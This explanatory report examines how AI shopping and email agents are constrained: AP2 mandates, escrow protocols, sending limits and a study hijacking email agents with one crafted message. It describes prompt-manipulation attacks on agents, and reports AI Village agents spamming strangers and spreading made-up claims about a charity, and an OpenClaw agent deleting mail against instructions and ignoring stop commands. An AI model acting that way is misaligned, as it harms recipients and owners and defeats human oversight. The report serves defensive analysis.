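The first version of AP2 focused on card payments with the user present. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (February 2026) found two gaps in it. Signatures protected a mandate from alteration, and the mandate had an expiry, but AP2 didn't require anyone to reject a mandate that was reused before it expired. An agent that retried a payment after a lost connection could therefore pay twice, and AP2 didn't require an idempotency key to prevent this.

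The second gap was that AP2 didn't require a strict check at the time of payment that the money was going to the intended merchant, which matters when many merchants share one payment processor. The paper proposes a separate verifier that would perform both checks during the payment.

Version 0.2 largely addresses the second gap, because a closed payment mandate must name the payee and include the hash of the merchant's checkout. Its protection against repeated use is weaker. The shopping agent must not reuse an open mandate unless it has received a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors are allowed but not required to reject overlapping mandates.

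The strictest duty therefore falls on the party that an attacker is most likely to manipulate. AP2's documentation suggests having ordinary code control the agent's signing key, so that the model can't sign a second purchase by itself. Another passage, probably by mistake, assigns the duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the shopping agent, meaning the language model.

If the signing code fails and nobody else rejects overlapping uses of the $120 mandate, the agent could use it at five checkouts and spend $595 on shoes. In the worst-case bound, the mandate limits c, the loss from one action, to $120. It limits B, the total budget, to $120 only if someone ensures it is used only once.

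For repeated purchases, such as weekly groceries, the user can set a total budget and a maximum number of payments. The credential provider has to keep a running total. If the mandate allows cards from two different wallets, each wallet may count only its own payments, so the agent could spend the full budget twice. AP2 doesn't describe a shared total that would prevent this.

AP2's documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum for one payment as a whole number of cents, but an example gives it as 100.50. It doesn't specify a unit for the total budget, though the example of 1000.00 looks like dollars. If the shopping agent writes a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents and the credential provider reads the number as dollars, the limit becomes $100,000.

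### The August 2026 analysis of version 0.2

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined version 0.2 as a whole. They found no complete public deployment to test, and Google's own code covered only part of the protocol, so they built a testbed. They considered five ways of deploying AP2, ranging from a single shopping agent talking to a single merchant agent to a marketplace with many hidden sellers. Across these, they listed 48 threats and gave each one a score:

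**Score = 0.97 × (S + A) / 2**

S is a standard severity rating for software vulnerabilities, from 0 to 10. A is the total score for ten properties of AI agents, such as autonomy, tool use and memory, each worth up to one point. The factor of 0.97 reflects that the attacks had been demonstrated but not seen in real use. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as High, and eight threats reached that level in at least one of the five architectures.

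The threats that would cost users the most don't necessarily get the highest scores. Manipulating what an agent reads before it drafts a mandate has an S of 8.3 and an A of 6.5, for a High score of 7.2. Reusing a mandate is more severe by the standard measure, with an S of 8.9, but it depends less on agent behaviour. Its A is only 4.0 in a system with one shopping agent, so its score is 6.3, or Medium.

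Eight independent raters applied the same method to a sample of 25 threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same band as the original ones. This suggests that other experts can reproduce the scores, but it doesn't show that the formula ranks the threats correctly.

The team developed five demonstrations, which together cover all eight High threats:

| What happened | Proposed fix |
|---|---|
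| A user asked for a camera for no more than $50 but approved a mandate that allowed $80, and the agent signed an $80 purchase | The trusted surface shows the exact maximum and rejects any amount above the user's limit |
| A merchant used tools reserved for the credential provider | The system ties each tool to one server, and every call carries a signature that identifies the caller's role |
| A merchant obtained payment tokens belonging to another merchant's customer | The credential provider records which merchant each token belongs to and refuses requests from others |
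| A purchase silently fell back to version 0.1 of AP2 | The shopping agent stops unless the protocol's identifier matches exactly |
| False risk information let someone with a stolen card avoid an extra identity check | The credential provider and processor accept only signed risk information from an authorised source |

In the camera demonstration, unlike the running-shoes example, the limit itself was wrong. Part of the shopping agent was supposed to compare the mandate with the user's request, but a change to its instructions had made it too lenient. The merchant then supplied an explanation for the higher amount. The mandate also did not restrict who could receive the money. The user saw the $80 maximum, took it for a safety margin and approved it.

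Aviv and colleagues propose that a merchant's text should never be a reason to raise a limit or remove a restriction, and that a fixed rule outside the model should determine when to alert the user. The trusted surface also needs the user's $50 limit to reject the $80. If it gets that limit from the agent, the same manipulation could change it too. It would be safer to have the user type the maximum into the trusted surface.

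The other four demonstrations exploit choices that AP2 leaves to developers or mistakes in implementing its design. For example, in AP2's design the trusted surface collects risk information, but the researchers found that Google's reference code lets the shopping agent write it. The demonstrations show that these attacks can work on the testbed, but not how often they would succeed against real companies or whether a bank or card network would have blocked the payments.

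The team also built a scanner that looks for these weaknesses in AP2 systems. With all its methods switched on, it found 14 of the 18 test cases. One of the four it missed involved manipulating an agent's context before signing, in a system that splits the shopping agent into several parts. Developers therefore can't rely on the scanner to rule out the kind of attack used in the shoe and camera examples.

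### What a valid mandate proves

The security section of AP2's documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every language model as a potential attacker. The signed limits are meant to contain the loss if someone manipulates an agent into choosing a bad product, but they don't guarantee that the agent will shop well. By that standard, AP2 works in the running-shoes example, and the rankings that Debi and colleagues observed are the kind of failure its design allows for.

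A signed mandate can stop an incorrect purchase that breaks its limits, but not one that stays within them. Other parts of the documentation describe broader protection. The FAQ, for example, cites the signed mandate as what prevents an agent from "hallucinating" and making an incorrect purchase.

The camera demonstration is a more serious problem for AP2 because the user's approval is supposed to guarantee that the limits are right. Most testers in Anthropic's approval experiment let a dangerous command through. Users may pay more attention to a mandate, since their own money is involved and they approve one per shopping task instead of dozens of commands per session. But a long product list or a plausible explanation from a merchant could still lead them to approve a bad limit.

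After a purchase, the mandates and signed receipts together provide evidence of what the user approved and what the shop sold. If the shop charges for an item that wasn't on the user's list, the user has strong evidence against it. With the $119 shoes, the evidence would help the shop, because it shows that the purchase was within the limits. The user's best option would be to return the shoes, if the shop accepts returns. AP2 doesn't hold the money until the goods arrive, as escrow can, and it leaves the rules for deciding disputes to others.

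### Support for AP2 since August

A merchant can announce its support for AP2 through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard that connects shopping agents with merchants. The version of UCP dated 25 August 2026 includes an extension for AP2 mandates. Merchants list the extension in a public file on their website, and it takes effect only if the shopping platform supports it too. The extension makes AP2 easier to adopt, but it isn't evidence that shops are using AP2. In late August, AP2's sample programs still simulated the payment companies.

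If either side lacks the extension, any checkout that goes ahead skips AP2's checks. An operator who depends on a $120 mandate should therefore have ordinary code stop the agent when the extension is inactive. Giving the agent a card with a $120 limit would also help, because the issuer applies that limit whether or not the shop supports AP2. The card limit can also stop the agent from using one mandate to buy five pairs of shoes.

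## Escrow in the Commerce Payments Protocol

Mandates and card limits restrict what an agent can pay, but the merchant can still collect the money before delivering anything. In an escrow, a third party or a program holds the payment until a stated condition is met, usually delivery. In 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the shop-software company Shopify released the Commerce Payments Protocol, an escrow program for purchases on a blockchain. It guarantees that buyers can recover money still held in escrow, but someone else has to decide whether the seller has delivered.

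### One-cent payments with x402

x402 is a protocol that lets an agent pay for a web service one request at a time. Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs one cent. The server answers its first request with the price and the status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent signs a permission to transfer one cent in a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer aims to keep it at the value of a currency such as the dollar, and repeats the request with the permission attached. A service called a facilitator checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain, and the server returns the forecast.

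Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, compare three x402 payment schemes:

- With "exact", the agent pays the advertised price, and nobody can reverse the transfer afterwards.
- With "upto", the agent signs a maximum, and the seller charges for actual usage.
- With "batch-settlement", the agent deposits money in a contract once and signs a voucher for each request. The seller redeems many vouchers in one transaction.

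In the worst-case bound, c is the advertised price under "exact" and the signed maximum under "upto", because the seller does the measuring. Under the batch scheme, the deposit caps the total that the seller can collect. None of the three schemes returns the money if the seller fails to deliver, so the seller would have to send it back in a separate payment. MPP's *Refunds* describes the same arrangement in another payment protocol for machines, where the service receives the money at once and any refund happens outside the protocol.

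That is tolerable for a forecast, because an agent that gets nothing loses a cent and can go elsewhere. It is a bigger problem for a $200 illustration that takes two weeks to draw. In May 2026, the x402 project accepted another scheme for refundable payments. *Add authCapture scheme specification* (A1igator, 2026) bases this scheme on the Commerce Payments Protocol.

### The six operations and who can call them

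A purchase begins when the buyer, or the buyer's agent, signs the payment terms. These include the seller, the maximum amount, the permitted fees, three deadlines and the party that may move the money, according to *Authorize a Payment* in the documentation for Base, the blockchain on which the protocol launched. The protocol's documents call that party the "operator". This report calls it the escrow administrator, because it uses "operator" for whoever runs the agent. The administrator can be an ordinary blockchain account, a company's service (Coinbase offers one) or another program.

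Shopify's *Commerce Payments Protocol* defines six operations:

| Operation | What happens to the money | Who can call it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorize | It moves from the buyer into escrow | Administrator | Before the buyer's permission expires |
| Capture | All or part of it moves from escrow to the seller | Administrator | Before the hold expires |
| Charge | It moves from the buyer through escrow to the seller in one step | Administrator | Before the buyer's permission expires |
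| Void | Whatever is left in escrow returns to the buyer | Administrator | At any time |
| Reclaim | Whatever is left in escrow returns to the buyer | Buyer | Only after the hold expires |
| Refund | The buyer gets back some or all of the captured amount | Administrator | Before the refund deadline |

The administrator can't redirect the payment or raise the maximum, because the buyer has signed a hash of the terms. It also can't act on payments that another administrator manages.

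The seller should wait for the authorize operation to succeed before starting work. Base warns that the buyer's signature only gives permission to collect the money, and that the funds aren't reserved until that operation succeeds. The contract collects each signed payment at most once, but developers have to put a new random value in the terms for every checkout attempt. An agent that forgets its first checkout and starts another would therefore create a second valid payment.

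Base's *Capture an Authorization* explains how to collect a payment in parts. If a shop has a hold on 100 units of the stablecoin USDC and ships part of an order, the administrator can capture 64 and leave 36 in escrow to capture or void later. Before each capture, the contract checks that the amount is available, the hold hasn't expired and the fee is within the signed range, but it doesn't require evidence that anything has shipped.

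### A $200 commission with three endings

Suppose an agent commissions a $200 illustration. It signs the terms on 1 March, and the administrator moves the money into escrow the same day. The hold expires on 15 March, and the refund deadline is 14 April.

If the illustrator delivers the file on 10 March, the administrator captures the $200, and the illustrator receives it minus any fee.

If the illustrator never delivers, the administrator can void the payment, which returns the full $200. If the administrator does nothing, the buyer can reclaim the money on or after 15 March without anyone's permission. By then the company has gone two weeks without its money. Someone has to send the reclaim request, so if the agent stopped running on 1 March, the operator needs another program or a person to watch for the deadline.

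In the third ending, the illustrator has drawn nothing but tells the administrator on 3 March that the work is finished, and the administrator captures the payment. The escrow is now empty, so the buyer has nothing to reclaim on 15 March. According to Base's *Refund a Payment*, a refund after capture can come from the seller, another address that the merchant controls or the administrator. If the illustrator has spent the $200 and the administrator won't cover it, the contract gives the buyer no other way to recover it.

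Shopify writes that users shouldn't have to trust any administrator in order to be safe. This is true when the administrator does nothing, but not when it pays out too early. Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that after an early payout, the buyer depends on a refund or, if the parties have agreed to allow one, a challenge. The seller may even control the payout, as in Shopify's example of a purchase, where the merchant later captures or voids the payment.

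An operator using the worst-case bound can set the recoverable share q to 1 for an undelivered order only if it can trust the administrator not to capture early. Otherwise q should be 0, as for an irreversible x402 transfer.

The buyer can't cancel early either. If someone notices on 2 March that the agent ordered the wrong illustration, only the administrator can return the money before the 15th. This protects the illustrator, who might otherwise start drawing and then find that the buyer had withdrawn the payment.

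### Card holds and freelance marketplaces

A card authorization also holds the money, but in the customer's own account. The hold typically lasts a few days to a week, according to commercetools' *Payment lifecycle*. A merchant can release the hold before capture, for example if an item is out of stock, according to PayPal's *Void an authorization*. With the Commerce Payments Protocol, the money leaves the buyer's wallet straight away, and the parties can agree on a hold long enough for a two-week commission.

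In both systems, the buyer doesn't control the capture. A card buyer can later open a dispute, but the Commerce Payments Protocol has no built-in equivalent.

A freelance marketplace is a closer match for the commission. Mohammadkhani and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the marketplace releases the payment when the buyer accepts the work. A developer could copy this by making the administrator a program that captures the payment only with the buyer's signature. Shopify suggests using such programs to return some control to buyers and sellers.

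That would prevent the third ending, but a buyer could then receive the illustration, say nothing until 15 March, reclaim the $200 and keep the file. Treating both sides fairly requires someone to settle disagreements, and that person needs evidence of delivery.

### Deadlines and the margin between them

The Agentic Settlement Protocol is a proposal for handling timing, evidence and disputes on top of this kind of escrow. Its latest draft is dated 31 August 2026. All three authors work for XDC AI, which is building the system and would be the administrator in its reference deployment. They report no measurements of cost, speed or what happens when requests arrive close to a deadline, so the draft is more useful as an account of what a hold needs than as evidence that the design works.

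The deadlines in a seller's booking system can conflict with those of the escrow. Suppose an agent books a hotel room that the hotel will hold until 18:00. If the escrow expires at 17:00 and the hotel confirms the booking at 17:30, the hotel has sold the room for money that the buyer can take back. If the escrow lasts until midnight and the hotel releases the room at 18:00, the buyer's money may stay in escrow for a room that is no longer available.

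The draft therefore adds an earlier deadline for confirming the booking:

**t_issue + M < t_h ≤ t_e − δ**

Here t_issue is the deadline for confirming the booking, t_h is when the escrow expires and t_e is when the hotel's hold ends. δ is the largest expected difference between the clocks. M, the margin the administrator needs to capture the money, covers sending the request, getting it into a block and waiting until the blockchain can no longer reverse it, plus δ. The reference deployment allows 60 seconds for sending, 120 seconds for getting into a block and 30 seconds for clock differences, and M comes to less than five minutes.

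In the hotel example, if the operator rounds M up to five minutes, the escrow must expire by 17:59:30 and the hotel must confirm before 17:54:30. After that, the connector, which is the software that links the administrator to the hotel's booking system, will not confirm, even though the hotel is still holding the room.

A capture can still arrive too late, for example after a long network outage. The contract then rejects it, and the buyer can reclaim the $200 even though the hotel has confirmed the room. The draft requires the administrator to pay the hotel from its own funds, so the hotel depends on the administrator having enough money. Without measurements, nobody can say how often captures would arrive late with a margin of under five minutes.

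The connector also has to handle lost replies. If its request to confirm the room times out, it must check the booking's status before trying again, since a second request could book a second room.

### Who attests to delivery

The draft assigns the job of confirming delivery according to what the agent is buying:

| Purchase | Evidence that triggers the payout | Suggested time to challenge |
|---|---|---|
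| Assets on a blockchain | The blockchain's own record | None |
| Shipped orders, confirmed appointments and travel | A receipt that the connector signs | 24 hours |
| On-site services, custom orders and invoices | A statement that the seller signs | 72 hours |
| Freelance work | The buyer's acceptance or an arbiter's ruling | Until the ruling |

For shipped orders, the receipt contains details such as the order number and the tracking number. The administrator puts a hash of it on the blockchain, so any later change to the receipt can be detected. Mohammadkhani and colleagues say this proves only that the connector asserted, at a particular time, that the seller's system had reported the shipment, not that the carrier shipped the parcel.

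The administrator runs the connector and registers its signing key, so the buyer relies on the same party for the evidence and the decision to pay. An administrator who issued a false receipt would at least risk getting caught, because an arbiter could compare the signed receipt with the shop's or the carrier's records.

A buyer who challenges a payment sends evidence to the arbiter, who can order a refund. The money comes first from the seller's balances and then from a pool that the administrator maintains. If these sources together can't cover the whole amount, the refund fails and the buyer doesn't get a partial payment.

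To keep the pool from running out, the draft caps the total value of each seller's sales that may still need refunds. Each amount is deducted from the available cap when the quote is issued, before the buyer has paid. Otherwise, the cap could fail in the same way as Stripe's delayed spending total. If a seller had used $90,000 of a $100,000 cap, a hundred buyers could each request a $1,000 quote at the same moment, and every quote would appear to fit. The total could then reach $190,000.

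The suggested 24-hour period for challenging a shipped order seems too short. The administrator can capture the payment as soon as the seller confirms shipment. If the parcel arrives three days later, the challenge period will already have ended when the buyer opens the box and finds it empty. Refunds remain possible for at least 30 days by default, but the seller's own system calculates how much the buyer gets.

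For the $200 commissioned illustration, the draft delays the payout until the buyer accepts the work or an arbiter rules on it. However, it doesn't require the contract to check for the buyer's acceptance before a capture, so enforcement appears to depend on the administrator. The first planned version, ASP-Lite, covers only the kinds of purchase that use connector receipts, so it wouldn't support the commission. ASP-Lite also doesn't require a way to file a challenge.

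If the agent decides whether to accept the work for the buyer, hidden text in the delivered file might manipulate it into approving the payment. Product descriptions manipulated a shopping agent in a similar way in the AP2 tests. A person should therefore look at the illustration before the agent accepts it.

Other designs also depend on the honesty of one party. Circle, the company that issues USDC, has published a refund contract with an arbiter who can let the seller withdraw money early. The seller must sign to accept the arbiter's fee, but the published function doesn't take the buyer's signature. Circle lists a malicious arbiter among the risks.

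Cryptography can provide better evidence for some digital services. *TrustedARI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for agents that use AI models and other services through an intermediary. The agent can verify that a response came from the intended provider and that the intermediary didn't alter it. But the design assumes that the provider is honest, so the evidence can't show whether the response was worth paying for.

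### Payments through a shared escrow

Some agents were already using an escrow by spring 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for public registries in which agents list themselves and receive ratings. They collected the records of 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 pieces of feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

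On the Base blockchain, 669 feedback records identified an x402 payment. In 668 of them, the money went to a single escrow contract. The contract belongs to the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system in which clients hire agents for jobs. The client pays the job's budget into escrow, the agent does the work, and an evaluator may check it. If the job succeeds, the escrow pays the agent's provider after deducting fees. If it fails or expires, the client gets the budget back.

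The 669 records are only about 0.5% of the feedback on Base, and they come from reviewers who chose to include payment details, so they don't show that nearly all agent payments go through escrow. Every job in the Agent Commerce Protocol uses the same contract, which explains the concentration. The study doesn't report how many jobs ended in payment or refund, or whether the evaluators judged the work correctly.

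Xiong and colleagues also couldn't reliably link escrow payments to particular registered agents, because the deposits didn't include a job number and the payout addresses didn't match any wallet declared in the registry. The direct payments they could attribute were small. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in total, so there was little experience there with payments as large as a $200 commission.

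Ratings wouldn't have helped a buyer choose a reliable seller either. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the feedback included no evidence of a payment or task. One extra rating was typically enough to raise an agent's average to 90 out of 100, and the median cost of doing this on Base was about a quarter of a cent.

### Wrong orders, false evidence and other harm

If the agent asks for an illustration of the wrong product and the illustrator draws it as requested, the illustrator has earned the $200. The hold gives the operator some time to notice the mistake, which an "exact" payment doesn't. But an illustrator who has already finished the work has little reason to agree to a void.

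Evidence of delivery can also be accurate but misleading. A dishonest seller could post a box of bricks with a real tracking number. The receipt would match the carrier's records, so comparing the two wouldn't expose the fraud. An arbiter would have to consider the buyer's photographs or account of what arrived, but the buyer might be lying to get a free order.

Escrow doesn't limit how many purchases an agent makes. An agent could commission fifty illustrations at $200 each, and all fifty would have valid holds. The Agentic Settlement Protocol relies on the agent's wallet to cap total spending, through a limit that the blockchain enforces.

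A refund also can't undo harm beyond the lost money. The agent might send the illustrator the confidential design of an unreleased product as part of the brief. The company could get its $200 back, but the illustrator would still have the design.

Agents can harm sellers without buying anything. Under the draft, a hotel has to set a room aside before the buyer signs the payment terms. An agent that requested quotes for every room in a small hotel could make the rooms unavailable to other guests until the quotes expired. Mohammadkhani and colleagues reduce this harm by making quotes expire quickly, but the agent could request new ones as soon as the old ones lapsed.

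## Email sent by the AI Village agents

Email normally goes out within seconds and can't be taken back once it reaches the wrong person, whereas escrow leaves time to recover a payment. In December 2025, agents in an experiment called AI Village sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails. One went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, who complained publicly.

AI Village is a project of AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do. Each agent has a computer, internet access and an account with Google Workspace, Google's email and office service for organisations. The agents share a group chat, and AI Digest publishes their activity online.

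### The task and the emails

AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the message that gave ten agents their task on 22 December. They were to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week, for a variety of people. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The message didn't mention email or limit whom the agents could contact.

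AI Digest says the agents sent hundreds of emails. Its page also includes running totals, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that part, and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors.

The evidence for the email to Pike is much better. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) extracted the agents' log from the data behind AI Village's public replay page. On 25 December, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in the record of a code change on GitHub. It opened Gmail in a browser, typed six paragraphs thanking him for his work, and clicked Send. The log entry recording the email as sent comes about six minutes after the entry containing his address. The log also lists emails that morning to Anders Hejlsberg, who designed C#, and Guido van Rossum, who created Python.

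The agent then checked that Gmail had displayed "Message sent" and that its Sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. This showed that an email went out, but the task required proof that the recipient was glad to get it. AI Digest's summary mentions only one confirmed positive response by Christmas Day.

Pike posted a screenshot of the email on the social network Bluesky and wrote that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. According to the summary, van Rossum replied to the agents with the single word "Stop", and the programmer Dan Abramov asked them to tell the whole village that spamming people is not kind. The summary lists both complaints at 18:10 UTC on 25 December, but the log records the email to van Rossum as sent at 18:28. The summary's timing therefore isn't reliable enough to show whether the agents kept emailing strangers after reading a complaint.

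### The false claims in earlier emails

The email to Pike described his career accurately, and AI Digest hasn't published a count of errors in the Christmas emails. The known false claims come from an earlier set of emails, which Tekofsky describes in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* on AI Digest's site. Over two weeks in autumn 2025, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, and most contained factual errors or made-up claims.

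In one task, the agents built a tool that checks whether someone qualifies for benefits and promoted it to charities. Heifer International, the only one that replied, turned them down twice. One agent told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Dozens of emails later, the agents were telling other organisations that Heifer was deploying it worldwide. Such a claim can harm Heifer even though it never received the emails, and the agents' operator would have to contact every recipient to correct it.

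Most of the 300 emails did no harm because the agents had also invented the addresses, so only a few dozen reached anyone. This accidental protection was much weaker by Christmas, when Claude Opus 4.5 was taking real addresses from GitHub.

On 26 December, AI Digest changed the agents' prompt and messaged them to stop emailing anyone who hadn't contacted them first. It soon extended this rule to comments and proposed code changes on GitHub. Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, told Willison that AI Digest should probably have done this during the earlier charity emails. He said the agents have email accounts because AI Digest wants to observe them doing real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event.

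AI Digest later added a human approval step. During the project's anniversary fundraiser, one of the agents, gemini-3-1-pro, reported in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* that the agents needed prior approval for any unsolicited outreach. Several of their requests were still waiting for a reviewer.

Willison first thought that a prompt was a poor fix, since AI Digest could have disabled the email accounts. He then pointed out that the agents had unrestricted browsers and could register for free webmail elsewhere, so some instruction was necessary. That justifies including the instruction but not relying on it alone, since an operator can also restrict the agent's own mail account and block other webmail sites at an outbound gateway.

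### When an email can no longer be stopped

Mail servers exchange messages through a standard called the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). An email sent from Gmail goes through these stages:

1. The agent writes a draft, which Gmail stores in the sender's mailbox. The operator can still change or delete it.
2. The agent clicks Send. Gmail waits between 5 and 30 seconds, depending on the user's settings, and shows an "Undo" button during that time.
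3. The message enters the provider's outgoing queue. The sending server looks up which server receives mail for the recipient's domain.
4. The sending server connects to that server, gives the sender's and recipient's addresses and transmits the message. The receiving server can refuse, for example because the address doesn't exist, and the sender then gets a notice that delivery failed.
5. If the receiving server accepts the message, it replies with the code 250. It is now responsible for delivering the message.
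6. The recipient's provider puts the message in the inbox or the spam folder, where the recipient can open it.

Gmail's "Undo send" works only in stage 2, before Gmail has sent the message. Clicking "Undo" cancels the sending and brings back the draft. Microsoft's Outlook can recall a message after sending it, but only between mailboxes in the same organisation, where one company controls both.

The operator can't withdraw an email after its acceptance in stage 5, because SMTP has no command for doing so. The recipient's provider could still delete the email before anyone reads it, as providers sometimes do with malware and phishing that they identify late. But an operator can't count on another company to search its customers' mailboxes for a wrong price or an unwanted thank-you note.

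Thirty seconds is also too short for most human checks. An agent could click "Undo" itself, but only if it noticed its mistake in time. The AI Village agent spent the moments after it sent the email confirming that it had gone out.

### Five limits on what an agent can send

An operator can restrict sending in several ways, and the recipient's provider adds a filter of its own. The email to Pike is a useful test of each:

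| Limit | Who enforces it | Would it have stopped the email to Pike? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to draft but not send | The agent's mail provider, or the operator's tool | Not for an agent using the Gmail website |
| Daily sending cap | The agent's mail provider | Not at Google's usual limit |
| Recipient allowlist | The agent's mail provider, as the operator configures it | Yes |
| Hold queue with review | The operator | Only if the reviewer rejected it |
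| Spam filter | The recipient's mail provider | No, it reached his inbox |

Draft-only permission lets an agent write an email but requires a person to send it. Microsoft's mail API supports this with separate permissions for creating and editing messages and for sending them. Gmail's API does not, because the token scope for composing drafts also allows sending. To get the same restriction with Gmail, an operator has to give the agent a tool with no send function and keep the token out of the agent's reach.

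Neither approach would have helped in AI Village, where the agents used Gmail in a browser. API permissions restrict only programs that call the API, so an agent logged in to the website can click every button a person can.

The drawback of draft-only permission is that a person has to send each email, and vendors are making that step optional. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, describes a setting that lets Claude send, reply to and forward Gmail messages without the user's approval. The summary, dated August, mentions no actual incidents.

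A recipient allowlist is a stronger limit for an agent that always deals with the same people. Google Workspace administrators can restrict a group of accounts to exchanging mail with listed addresses and domains. The mail service enforces the restriction, so it applies whether the agent uses the website or the API. An agent limited to the AI Village team couldn't have emailed Pike from its Workspace account. An allowlist doesn't suit an agent that handles enquiries from new customers.

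AI Digest's rule of 26 December is a compromise, since it lets the agents reply to anyone who emails them first. Ordinary code could enforce the rule by checking whether the recipient had previously emailed the agent's account. As far as published reports show, AI Digest only instructed the agents to follow it.

A hold queue keeps outgoing messages on the operator's side until a person or a program has checked them. Google Workspace can quarantine outgoing mail that matches a rule, and Microsoft Exchange can send a message to a moderator for approval. Review would have been practical for the agent that emailed Pike, which spent about 15 minutes on each of the three emails it sent that morning. A reviewer would have seen from the first few emails on 22 December that the agents were writing to strangers, and AI Digest could have stopped the campaign then, without anyone having to judge hundreds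 of emails.

The recipient's provider runs the spam filter, so neither the agent nor its operator can change the settings. Filters check for signs such as forged senders, known scams and large volumes of similar mail. A polite, individually written email from a genuine Workspace account has few of these signs, and Pike's screenshot shows the message in his inbox. If recipients complain, providers may filter later mail from the same domain more strictly, but this doesn't protect the first recipients and could also send the operator's legitimate mail to spam.

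### 2,000 wrong prices and a ten-minute hold

Google limits a paid Workspace account to 2,000 messages a day. Suppose a shop's agent has to email a new price to 5,000 customers, one message each. It mixes up dollars and euros and sends 20 wrong messages a minute. The number that get through is:

**Wrong messages sent = min(N, r × max(0, T − h))**

N is the daily cap, r is the number of messages per minute, T is the number of minutes until someone stops the outgoing mail, and h is the length of the hold in minutes. The formula assumes that stopping the mail also freezes the messages still in the hold queue.

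| When someone stops the mail | Sent without a hold | Sent with a ten-minute hold |
|---|---|---|
| After 8 minutes | 160 | 0 |
| After 30 minutes | 600 | 400 |
| After 3 hours | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The agent reaches the cap after 100 minutes. If nobody notices by the next day, it can send another 2,000 messages, and all 5,000 customers will have the wrong price by the third day.

A ten-minute hold can stop at most 200 messages, the number the agent produces in that time. It helps most when someone reviews the waiting messages, because they can see the wrong price in any one of them and cancel them all. Without a reviewer, the hold only delays the damage, because no customer receives a message in the first ten minutes and so none can warn the shop. Pike's screenshot dates from about four hours after his email arrived, so a ten-minute hold that nobody checked would have changed nothing for him.

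A longer hold helps more but also delays correct messages. The operator could hold only risky messages, such as emails to new recipients or large batches with nearly identical text, and let replies to known customers go out immediately. The operator could also require approval for the first ten messages of any batch, which in this example would catch the error before any customer saw it.

Google's daily cap is far too high to have affected AI Village. Claude Opus 4.5 had 59 emails in its Sent folder after writing to Pike, about 3% of the cap. The cap applies to each account separately, so the total allowed rises with the number of agents. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that the village later grew to 27 agents. If each has its own Workspace account with the usual cap, together they could send 54,000 messages a day.

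An operator can set a lower limit. Microsoft 365 lets administrators set hourly and daily limits for particular accounts, and an operator whose agent sends email through a gateway can count messages there. According to the running totals on AI Digest's page, Claude Haiku sent 24 emails on the first day and Claude Opus sent 11, so a cap of 20 a day would have held back only four of those emails. The log lists the email to Pike as the agent's third on Christmas Day, so only a daily cap below three would have stopped it.

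### The prompt-injection study of email agents

Nobody attacked the AI Village agents, but an agent that reads incoming mail is exposed to text from anyone who knows the address. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues tested whether a single email could make such an agent misuse its owner's mailbox. Their attacker knows only the victim's address and has no password or access to the victim's computer, mail server or agent. The attacker must wait for the agent to read the email in the course of its work.

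One of the study's two parts was a set of controlled trials on four frameworks for building email agents. The researchers compared their own attack with standard prompt injections, which openly tell the agent to do something else. The standard attacks succeeded in 4.58% to 8.13% of trials, and the new attack succeeded in 73.54% (353 of 480).

In the second part, the researchers tested 63 real email applications across six language models and ten email providers. They couldn't see inside these products, so they judged success by observable results. They hijacked all 63, and the first success took fewer than two attempts on average.

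One success was enough to count an application as vulnerable, so the result doesn't show that every malicious email works on every product. But making two attempts takes an attacker almost no effort, and the low success rate of the standard attacks suggests that a product can pass a test that uses familiar injections and still be easy to hijack.

Wu and colleagues reported their findings to 67 vendors, 22 of which formally acknowledged the risk. The study led to 16 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Most existing general-purpose defences didn't stop the attack, though some that check whether an action fits the user's task reduced its success rate. The researchers' prototype, which adds a verification step before the agent acts, blocked it effectively, but the applications they tested had no such step.

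The harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can search the mailbox and send email can find private messages and forward them to the attacker. It can also send phishing emails from the victim's own account, which makes them more convincing to colleagues and harder for spam filters to catch. Because many other services send login codes and password resets by email, the damage can spread to the victim's accounts on those services too.

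A daily cap is almost useless here because one email can contain everything the attacker wants. Draft-only permission works better, since the stolen messages would stay in a draft until a person sent them. But the agent could still delete mail or give its user a false summary, and deceptive output is one of the study's four kinds of harm.

The rule that agents may email only people who have written first gives no protection here, because the attacker wrote first and so counts as an approved recipient. An allowlist that the operator maintains by hand prevents this, unless the attacker has taken over a listed person's account.

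### An agent that tried to delete an inbox

Deleting email is often easier to reverse than sending it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had started acting on her inbox against her instructions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which relies on a single Business Insider report, says the agent tried to delete emails although she had told it to ask for approval first.

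Yue said the agent had lost that instruction during context compaction, when software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limits. It continued after she repeatedly told it to stop, so she had to shut it down on the Mac mini where it was running. The database entry describes an attempt, so it is unclear whether she lost any mail.

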